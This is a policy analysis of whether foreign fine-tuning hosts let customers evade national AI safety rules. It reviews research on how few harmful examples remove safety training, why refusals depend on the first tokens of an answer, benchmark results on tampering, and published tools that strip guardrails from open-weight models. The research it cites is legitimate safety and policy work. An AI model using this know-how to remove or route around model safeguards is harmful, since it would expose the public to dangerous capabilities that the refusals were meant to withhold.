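# Cross-border fine-tuning services and national AI safety rules

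## Fine-tuning, the services that sell it, and the argument about borders

Fine-tuning means training an existing artificial intelligence (AI) model further on a comparatively small dataset. Companies and researchers use it to give a general-purpose model a specialist vocabulary, a house style, or a better grasp of a language that its developer neglected. Many lack the computers to do this themselves, so they buy it from a fine-tuning service, or host. The customer sends data over the internet, and the host trains the model on machines it controls.

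Fine-tuning services can be sold across borders. If a little fine-tuning is enough to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, a customer whose country restricts unsafe models might buy that fine-tuning from a host abroad. Whether this would defeat the country's rules depends partly on how models work and partly on whom the law can reach.

### Weights, safety training and LoRA

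A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies the file of weights has copied the model.

Developers produce the weights in stages, as described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material through the network, and software adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then trains the model on much smaller sets of data, showing it good answers or rewarding the answers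 that people prefer. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. Its effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can train the weights further can in principle change those effects. Developers also use filters to inspect requests and answers, but these are separate programs and work only while somebody runs them.

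Retraining every weight of a large model is still expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become very popular. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes such a table, W₀, with its d rows and k columns, and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so that the adapted model computes with

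W = W₀ + BA

B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first and changes only as training proceeds. The method saves space because r can be tiny. In GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, d was as high as 12,288. A square table of that size holds about 151 million numbers; with r set to 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's tables, and the file they had to save for each new version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The full model must still be present when the add-on runs, but one copy can support many add-ons, so a hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes.

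Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, loses little quality, at least on ordinary jobs. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that sells fine-tuning, reports experiments in which LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the add-on could hold. The article also lists two practical advantages, both of which matter for a trade across borders. A single server can keep many customers' add-ons in memory and run them side by side, and a small add-on is easy to move between machines.

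### Open-weight and closed models

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model keeps them private, and everyone else uses the model through a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, data and code are free to all. At one of the middle levels, the developer keeps the weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), argued that this kind of access brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

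Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A website can take the model down, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made, and anyone with a copy can retrain it, leave out the filters and run it unobserved. These models are also capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

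Open weights also have considerable benefits. Groups that could never afford pre-training adapt them to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, often on their own machines, so sensitive data stay there. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) is mostly about the dangers, but it also points out that academic research on model safety relies on fine-tuning. A government that banned fine-tuning outright would lose these benefits.

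A customer looking abroad for fine-tuning needs the developer's cooperation if the model is closed, because the developer holds the weights. If the model is open-weight, any company with suitable computers can host the service, in any country, without the developer's permission.

### A hosted job from start to finish

A tutorial from Together AI, an American host, shows how little the customer has to do. The customer first picks a base model, the existing model that the host will train further. The tutorial uses Qwen3.5 9B, a fairly small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The customer then puts the training data, here a public collection of question-and-answer conversations, into the required format and uploads the file, and the host's server checks the format. The customer chooses settings such as the number of passes through the data (three in the example) and starts the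 job. The host finds available chips, trains a LoRA add-on and stores the result as a private model in the customer's account. The whole example takes roughly 20 to 40 minutes.

According to Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, the customer can either leave the new model on the host's machines, send it requests and pay by the minute, or download it. A LoRA customer can download either the add-on alone, to attach to a copy of the base model, or a merged file that contains both and runs by itself.

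With a closed model, the provider keeps the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes almost the same sequence: the customer uploads at least ten examples, OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer receives a name to use when calling the new model. OpenAI is winding this service down. It no longer admits new users, but existing users can still start training jobs for some months.

Computer scientists who study the security of these services usually consider only models that stay with the provider. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful training data, defines fine-tuning-as-a-service as one in which the provider trains the model, keeps it on its own infrastructure and gives the user access through an API. It concludes that the provider is then fully responsible for safety. That is reasonable while the provider hosts the model, because it can filter the model's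 answers, monitor how the customer uses it and shut it off. Once the customer has downloaded the weights, the provider can do none of these things, so it has to make any checks before the download.

### Five parties, possibly in five countries

A fine-tuning job involves at least five parties: the developer of the base model, the host, the owner of the computers, the customer, and the people the finished model affects.

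Fine-tuning a model can involve companies in several countries. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, in which the customer writes the training procedure and the company runs it on open-weight models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reported that the base models available at launch included Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that the service ran on Thinking Machines' own computing clusters. More recently, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Thinking Machines would expand its use of Google's machines, and SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) reported that the company would move some of its work there. So a Brazilian firm could have an American host train a Chinese model on another American company's computers, then use the result to answer customers in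 Portugal.

Even "the country of the computers" is ambiguous, because a data centre can stand in one country while a company from another runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by value. These figures are rough, since the researchers could not identify any operator for projects worth more than a third of the total.

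Each of the five parties gives some government a reason to claim authority, and the claims can overlap or leave gaps. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises the awkward question of how European regulators should treat someone who fine-tunes a model for a local purpose after an unconnected developer broke European privacy law by training it on Europeans' personal data.

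### The argument

In print, the worry about borders appears most clearly in the work of Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules. The changes that matter most for safety, Gomes adds, take so little computing that they fall below the thresholds at which European law takes notice of a modified model. Gomes draws from this a case for safeguards built into computer chips. One can accept the worry without accepting the remedy. Narrowed to hosted fine-tuning, the argument runs as follows:

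1. Modest fine-tuning removes a model's safety training.
2. Services abroad let people do this who otherwise could not or would not.
3. The customer's country cannot bind those services, in law or in practice.

Therefore the country's safety rules fail to prevent what its lawmakers meant them to prevent.

Premise 1 depends largely on the words "modest" and "removes". The data, money and skill required have to be within reach of an ordinary customer. The fine-tuned model has to answer requests that the base model refused, and answer them competently, since a model that complies but can no longer produce accurate chemistry, for example, is not much of a threat. This also has to be true of models capable enough for a government to care about. And removing safety training has to make a practical difference, which it may not do if the customer can use the model only through a host that still filters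 inputs and outputs.

Premise 2 is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Chan and colleagues set out the reasoning about cheaper fine-tuning in general, and it also applies to hosts. Suppose a person would gain b from misusing a model and faces a burden c, which combines money, effort, and the risk of getting caught. That person goes ahead if b is greater than c. A foreign service that lowers the burden to c′ changes the behaviour only of people for whom b lies between c′ and c, since those with stronger motives would have acted anyway and those with weaker ones still would not act. Premise 2 is therefore true only if a fair number of people fall in that range.

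The foreign host must also be compared with the best option the customer already had. For an open-weight model, the customer may be able to download the weights and train them privately, or use a host at home. If either would work as well, the foreign host adds nothing to what the customer could already do. Chan and colleagues also mention that cheap fine-tuning helps people who defend against attacks, so the harm from extra misuse has to be weighed against that benefit.

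Premise 3 combines two weaknesses that lawyers treat separately. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for a person or an act. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority and practical power to compel compliance with those rules. A country needs both kinds of jurisdiction to bind a foreign host, so the premise holds if either is missing.

However, Premise 3 assumes more than it seems to, because it holds only if indirect pressure on a host, through the company that rents it computers, also fails. Richardson and colleagues explain that international law lets a state claim authority over conduct that has substantial effects on its territory, and over its own nationals and companies when they act abroad. Such a claim does not by itself give the state control, but a host with no office in the customer's country may still rent its computers from a company that has one. Richardson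 and colleagues suggest that data centre operators could keep records and enforce rules on a government's behalf.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only for rules that fine-tuning abroad gets around. For example, a host beyond the country's reach can ignore a duty to vet its customers. Fine-tuning abroad can also undermine a duty on developers to test a model before release. Nobody breaks that rule when a foreign host retrains the model a month later, but the test results no longer apply to the model people are using. A ban on using a model without safeguards still binds a customer who lives in the country, wherever the training took place, though the authorities have difficulty detecting violations. The same is true of laws against fraud when a fraudster uses a foreign host to prepare a fraud at home.

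"Fail" is also a strong word for a rule that stops most people but lets a determined few through. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those few can do with the model.

Finally, all three premises have to be true of the same models, customers and hosts. They would not support the argument if safety training were easy to remove from small open-weight models that anyone can retrain at home, but foreign hosts made a real difference only for very large models, which the hosts beyond any government's reach could not train. The number of cases in which all three premises hold determines how much the argument should worry a government.

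## How much fine-tuning removes safety training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Premise 1 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning two models that were then current. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they trained through OpenAI's commercial service. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that received the worst grade.

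Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, which reached 80% with a hundred examples. The ten-example job at OpenAI cost less than $0.20, and the company's checks at the time did not stop it. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had largely stopped refusing harmful requests rather than simply memorising ten bad answers.

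Qi and colleagues also found that customers who mean no harm can weaken a model's safety training. They trained the same models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both.

Both models are now obsolete. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), people who fine-tune models now commonly mix safety examples into the training data. This helps, but it did not restore the model's original safety in the 2023 experiments, where GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers 23% of the time after training on a hundred harmful examples and a hundred safety examples. More recent work has confirmed the basic result on newer models, though the numbers vary more. *Security in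 the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Some attacks that had worked on earlier models had little effect on recent ones, but harmless data could still weaken safety training.

### Why so little is enough

The usual explanation is that safety training changes a thin layer of behaviour and leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) gave the best-known version of this idea, "shallow" alignment. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and an answer that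 begins this way naturally continues as a refusal.

A little probability theory shows why this can be a shortcut. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer to it, with first token h₁. The probability that the model gives this answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring the whole product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor, which describes how the model would continue if it got past the first token, can stay unchanged. A developer who looks only at the model's normal answers will see a safe model whether or not the second factor has changed.

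The researchers found that real models had taken something like this shortcut. They took versions of Llama-2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B that had never had safety training, and supplied the opening words of a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so half a dozen words did most of the work of safety training. They also compared each model with its safety-trained counterpart, position by position, along a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

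D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and untrained models give to each possible next token v. It is zero when the two models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not normally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Methods that reward the model for good answers also rarely teach this, because they score only what the model itself writes, and a model that always opens with a refusal never writes enough of a harmful answer to be penalised for it.

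If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, fine-tuning has little to undo. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the weights, and the model's behaviour changed most at the first few tokens. When they repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the share ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but the penalty helps only if whoever controls the training wants to keep the model safe.

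In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmless data and examined how this changed refusals inside the models. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's internal state from the intact model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. After training on a hundred harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. Ten examples could hardly have retaught the model which requests are harmful, so fine-tuning had probably not erased that knowledge. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this view with its finding that a model's internal recognition of harm gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

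Deliberate attacks may damage safety training more deeply than accidents do. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten harmful examples shifted the internal pattern that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals depended on, and that harmful requests activated this pattern less and less. The more reassuring explanation, that the refusal signal stays intact but is overridden by something else, may therefore apply mainly to accidental damage.

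It is also unclear why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training at all. One explanation is that a few unusual examples conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the hundred examples that conflicted least, and the rate of harmful answers still exceeded 52%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues instead that safety depends on a small part of the weights. In one earlier experiment, removing a particular 3% of them destroyed safety, while similar cuts elsewhere left the model's abilities intact. On this account, training on an unrelated task leaves this part alone at first, but the direction of the updates changes during training, and later updates begin to alter it.

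Papers differ on how widely this explanation applies. *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still treats the shallowness of current safety training as known, but the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the experiments cover particular models and do not establish that all safety-trained models share one shallow structure. Safety training also does not have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method over a whole answer, with much of the gain well past the opening.

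Safety training that extends beyond the first few words of a response may still not withstand harmful fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer. It resisted several attacks that rely on the wording of a request or the model's settings, and it held up better than the original model under harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety training, though in several cases less completely than in the original.

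### TamperBench

Most of these experiments used their own data, tests and training settings, so their results are difficult to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

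The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two are fine-tuning on harmless data, six are fine-tuning on harmful data, and one disturbs the model's internal state as it runs but leaves the weights unchanged. For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, software tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. It kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on lost ability. The search matters because results can vary greatly with details such as the size of each update, and a real attacker can try again.

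StrongREJECT, an automated grader, measures harmfulness by scoring each answer from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A model that agrees to help but offers only two vague sentences scores much lower than one that gives a detailed plan.

All 21 models, including the hardened ones, had a worst score above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA did almost as much damage as retraining all the weights, though it takes less computation. Scores across the models averaged 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full retraining.

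These figures are useful because they exclude models that lost too much ability. Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 45% before tampering, so it had to score at least roughly 40.5% afterwards. When the researchers dropped the limit and let the software maximise harmfulness alone, it found settings that severely damaged the model, such as one that cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state poses little threat even if it complies with harmful requests, and StrongREJECT cannot be relied on to detect the damage because a wrong answer can also be specific and convincing.

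The headline figure is the score after tampering, not the increase, and some models started high. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering. The 21 models also include some that came straight from pre-training and had little or no safety training to lose. One of these, Qwen3-4B-Base, reached a worst score of 0.89, slightly above the 0.85 of the version its developer had trained further. For such models, the result shows that fine-tuning can teach compliance with harmful requests. The Llama models are better evidence for Premise 1 because their developer gave them substantial safety training, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct still reached 0.88.

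### Accidents and attacks

The harmful-data results are far more consistent than the harmless-data results, though people often cite the two together as if they showed the same weakness. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues report an average score of 0.85 across the malicious kinds of tampering and 0.35 across the harmless ones, even though the software searched for the most damaging settings in both cases.

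Accidental loss of safety training depends on many factors. Guo and colleagues trained two models on harmless Alpaca data, with the following results. MMLU is related to the exam in TamperBench but is easier.

| Training on harmless data | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
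| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples seriously damaged safety training when the researchers retrained all the weights, but did no damage when they used LoRA. With 5,000 examples, LoRA protected the Qwen model's safety training fairly well and the Llama model's badly. Since hosts commonly sell LoRA, the figures in the second row probably overstate the damage when a customer with no harmful intent orders a small job.

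The same row also shows a loss of ability. Guo and colleagues call it mild compared with the loss of safety, but Llama-3.1-8B lost a fifth of its MMLU score. A limit like TamperBench's would have excluded that run but admitted the Qwen run, where the loss was about 6%.

How much safety training is lost also depends on the kind of data. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three ordinary tasks. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, to 15.4% after database queries and only to 3.3% after school mathematics. Gemma 7B stayed below 3% on all three.

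Governments face different problems when customers weaken a model's safety training by accident and when they do it deliberately. A customer who does it by accident would usually be glad to know, and the repair takes little data. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fifty safety examples restored refusals even after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Requiring models to be tested again after fine-tuning could therefore do a lot of good. It would do little about customers who want to remove the refusals, who are the concern in the argument about borders.

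### Refusal and ability

A model that stops refusing has not learned anything new. How dangerous it becomes depends on what it already knew, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure the two things separately. They worked with Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For knowledge they used a multiple-choice test on subjects related to weapons of mass destruction, with questions that are harmless in themselves, so that refusals would not distort the result. For compliance they counted how often a model answered openly dangerous questions. They then multiplied the two:

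effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. The score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so a model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 at 5% compliance and about 0.81 at 95%. A model with 55% accuracy would reach only 0.52 at 95% compliance. Refusals therefore hide more capability in larger models, and removing the safeguards raises their scores by more.

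This is another problem for rules that require tests only before release. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the original models looked about equally safe at nearly every size because refusals kept their scores low. Such tests are therefore of little use for predicting which models would be most dangerous after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also add dangerous abilities, which is much harder than removing safety training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do this at OpenAI before the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

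Removing the model's refusals was the easier step. Further training that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity and in biology, where it learned to use a web browser better.

In biology, the altered model's scores rose substantially, but part of the rise came from the loss of refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model did better than human experts. The altered model remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that purpose. In cybersecurity, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The released model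 had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

In OpenAI's own tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one biology test and no better on the rest. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded the model had not reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

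OpenAI stood to benefit from a result that let it publish the model, and Wallace and colleagues concede that better data and tools might have increased the model's dangerous skills further. Still, fine-tuning on ten examples for a few cents removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while a well-funded expert team could add only a limited amount of dangerous skill to gpt-oss-120b.

A foreign host that sells small training jobs therefore mainly gives customers access to capabilities a model already has. How much that matters depends on the model, and the ceiling OpenAI found in August 2025 was for a model that is now more than a year old. Since the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, as Hossain and colleagues note, today's are well beyond that ceiling. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress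 continued at a similar pace.

### Objections to the evidence

Many of the experiments used small models, but Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter search on two larger ones, with 64 harmful examples and LoRA. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-weight relative, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. Together with the results for the 405-billion-weight Llama model and gpt-oss-120b, these scores make it unlikely that size alone protects a model from losing its safety training.

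There is less evidence for the most capable models of 2026. In July the British and American governments' AI institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). After the weights were published, the news site Forkast (2026) wrote that users could remove any remaining safety constraints with minimal fine-tuning. That is probably right, but Forkast inferred it from research on earlier models. Guo and colleagues consider it an open question whether their explanation holds for very large models.

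Another objection is that these studies measure models' answers, which don't hurt anyone by themselves. In most of the studies, an AI model grades the answers, and the grades depend somewhat on which test is used. In TamperBench, increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with increases on three other safety tests. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, accuracy multiplied by compliance, could overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones on the same subject.

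Even if graders misjudged many individual answers, a jump from 2% to 89% would still show that refusals disappear. The objection is stronger against claims about harm. OpenAI's biology tests were closer to practice than most, since scientists with doctorates wrote some of the questions from procedures they had carried out. But finding an error in a written procedure does not show that a model can guide a beginner through the laboratory work. The experiments establish that fine-tuning makes models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, but not how useful those answers are.

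The last objection, which is partly right, is that fine-tuning damages the model, leaving an attacker with a compliant but inferior product. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points after fine-tuning, although larger models lost less. TamperBench's limit rules out the worst cases, but it relies on one multiple-choice exam. Hossain and colleagues show that when a model loses a tenth of its score on that exam, it usually loses as much on tests of coding, mathematics and conversation. However, a model that passes the exam may still have lost other abilities.

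However, an attacker can avoid much of the damage. OpenAI's team removed refusals and kept general performance with only mild adjustment of the settings. An attacker can also edit refusals out of the weights without any training, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that one method of doing this left the quality of answers almost unchanged. Models altered in this way are already in circulation. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy at West Point, describes pilot tests that found almost no guardrails left in such models.

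Skill affects the result. TamperBench's figures are for an attacker who can run dozens of trials and pick the best, and OpenAI's are for a team of specialists. A customer who places a single order with a host might do worse. Yet when Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could set only the number of passes through the data, and the company's software chose everything else. Ten examples were still enough to remove the safety training.

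## What hosted services add to models anyone can download

Premise 2 is that services abroad let people remove a model's safety training when they otherwise could not or would not. The ease of fine-tuning does not establish this and may even count against it. If a host needs only a handful of examples and a little computing power to remove the training, customers may be able to do it themselves at home.

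Someone who wants a model that does not refuse can get one in three ways. The developer of a closed model may offer to fine-tune it, a host may fine-tune an open-weight model, or the customer can use a model whose refusals someone else has already removed. These options differ in whose cooperation the customer needs, where the training happens and who holds the weights afterwards.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

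The market for fine-tuning closed models has shrunk at OpenAI and Anthropic and grown at Google.

OpenAI stopped admitting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 active customers will also be unable to start new jobs on its self-serve platform. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 at New Year will therefore have about two weeks to use the result. OpenAI's published timeline gives no reason for the withdrawal, so it would be rash to call it a safety measure.

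Anthropic offered fine-tuning through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), customers could train a private copy of Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but only in Amazon's Oregon data centres. In July 2026 it was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, but that entry was out of date. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon had moved the model to "Legacy" status in Oregon on 10 March, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs, and it removed the model there on 10 September. Amazon customers now appear unable to fine-tune any Claude model, though Amazon still offers fine-tuning of its own closed models, the Nova series, in Virginia.

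Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of fine-tuning for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Training runs in the United States or the European Union. Customers then send requests to the tuned model on Google's machines, in either of those places or through a global address.

None of these services is beyond the reach of the law. An independent foreign host could offer to fine-tune a closed model only if somebody had stolen the weights. Google is a foreign service for a customer in Brazil, but it has offices and paying customers in many countries. It also keeps the tuned model, so it can continue to filter the answers.

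### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Open-weight models are available for fine-tuning in more places, and the customer can often take the result away.

Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists 24 base models, including Google's own Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. Customers can train them in Iowa, Ohio, Oregon, the Netherlands, Singapore or Jakarta. Google saves the finished weights to the customer's storage, and the customer can export them and run the model elsewhere.

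Google recommends that customers let its software choose where each job runs. The software picks a supported region with free capacity, so a firm in Rotterdam could have its model trained in Jakarta without asking for that. Some cross-border fine-tuning is a side effect of how cloud companies distribute work, and a government would learn very little about evasion by counting such jobs.

Customers can already buy this kind of fine-tuning on machines in the Netherlands, Singapore and Indonesia, though from an American company. European or Asian companies could offer the same service.

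The market changes quickly, as Amazon's offers show, so any rule that named particular services or models would soon need revising. Amazon's July list for Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to many companies' models, included seven Llama models, all in Oregon. Four of them were already gone by then, and Amazon closed the other three to new fine-tuning jobs on 30 September. Bedrock also sells reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grading program scores the model's answers and training favours those that score well. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists two open-weight models for this, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, again in Oregon. In March, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced a dozen more open-weight models for SageMaker AI, a separate service, the largest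 of them gpt-oss-120b.

Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker-cookbook* explains that the company's service, Tinker, trains LoRA add-ons for open-weight models as large as Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion weights, and that customers can download what they have trained. In July 2026 the company also published its own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and that Inkling could also be fine-tuned on Tinker. Potential customers can therefore compare using Tinker with downloading Inkling and fine-tuning it themselves.

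Customers pay mostly for convenience. Training a large model requires keeping many machines working together, and VentureBeat reported when Tinker launched that Thinking Machines does this for the customer. Customers also avoid buying hardware that would sit idle after one job.

Google's distillation service also offers more than convenience. It trains a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher" model. The teacher is GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, and the students have up to 32 billion weights. Google recommends the method for mathematics and for scientific or medical questions that need several steps of reasoning, if the teacher is much better at the task than the student. Unlike removing refusals, distillation can give a small model skills it lacked. But Google classes GLM 5.2 as an open model, so a well-equipped group could do the same on its own machines.

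### Models that somebody has already altered

The remaining offer requires no training by the customer. Some people alter an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses requests, then publish the new weights for others to download. A provider can also run such a model on its own computers and let users send it requests, as they would with an ordinary chatbot. In both cases, any number of people can use the model once one person has altered it.

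In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report that the Irish Times also carried, the creator of one tool for removing refusals said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. The creator also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release.

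These figures come from someone with a reason to make the tool sound popular, and one person may download many models. But even if the true number of downloads were a tenth of that claimed, it would be over a million. Not all users mean harm. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes that people complain about ordinary chatbots refusing innocent requests.

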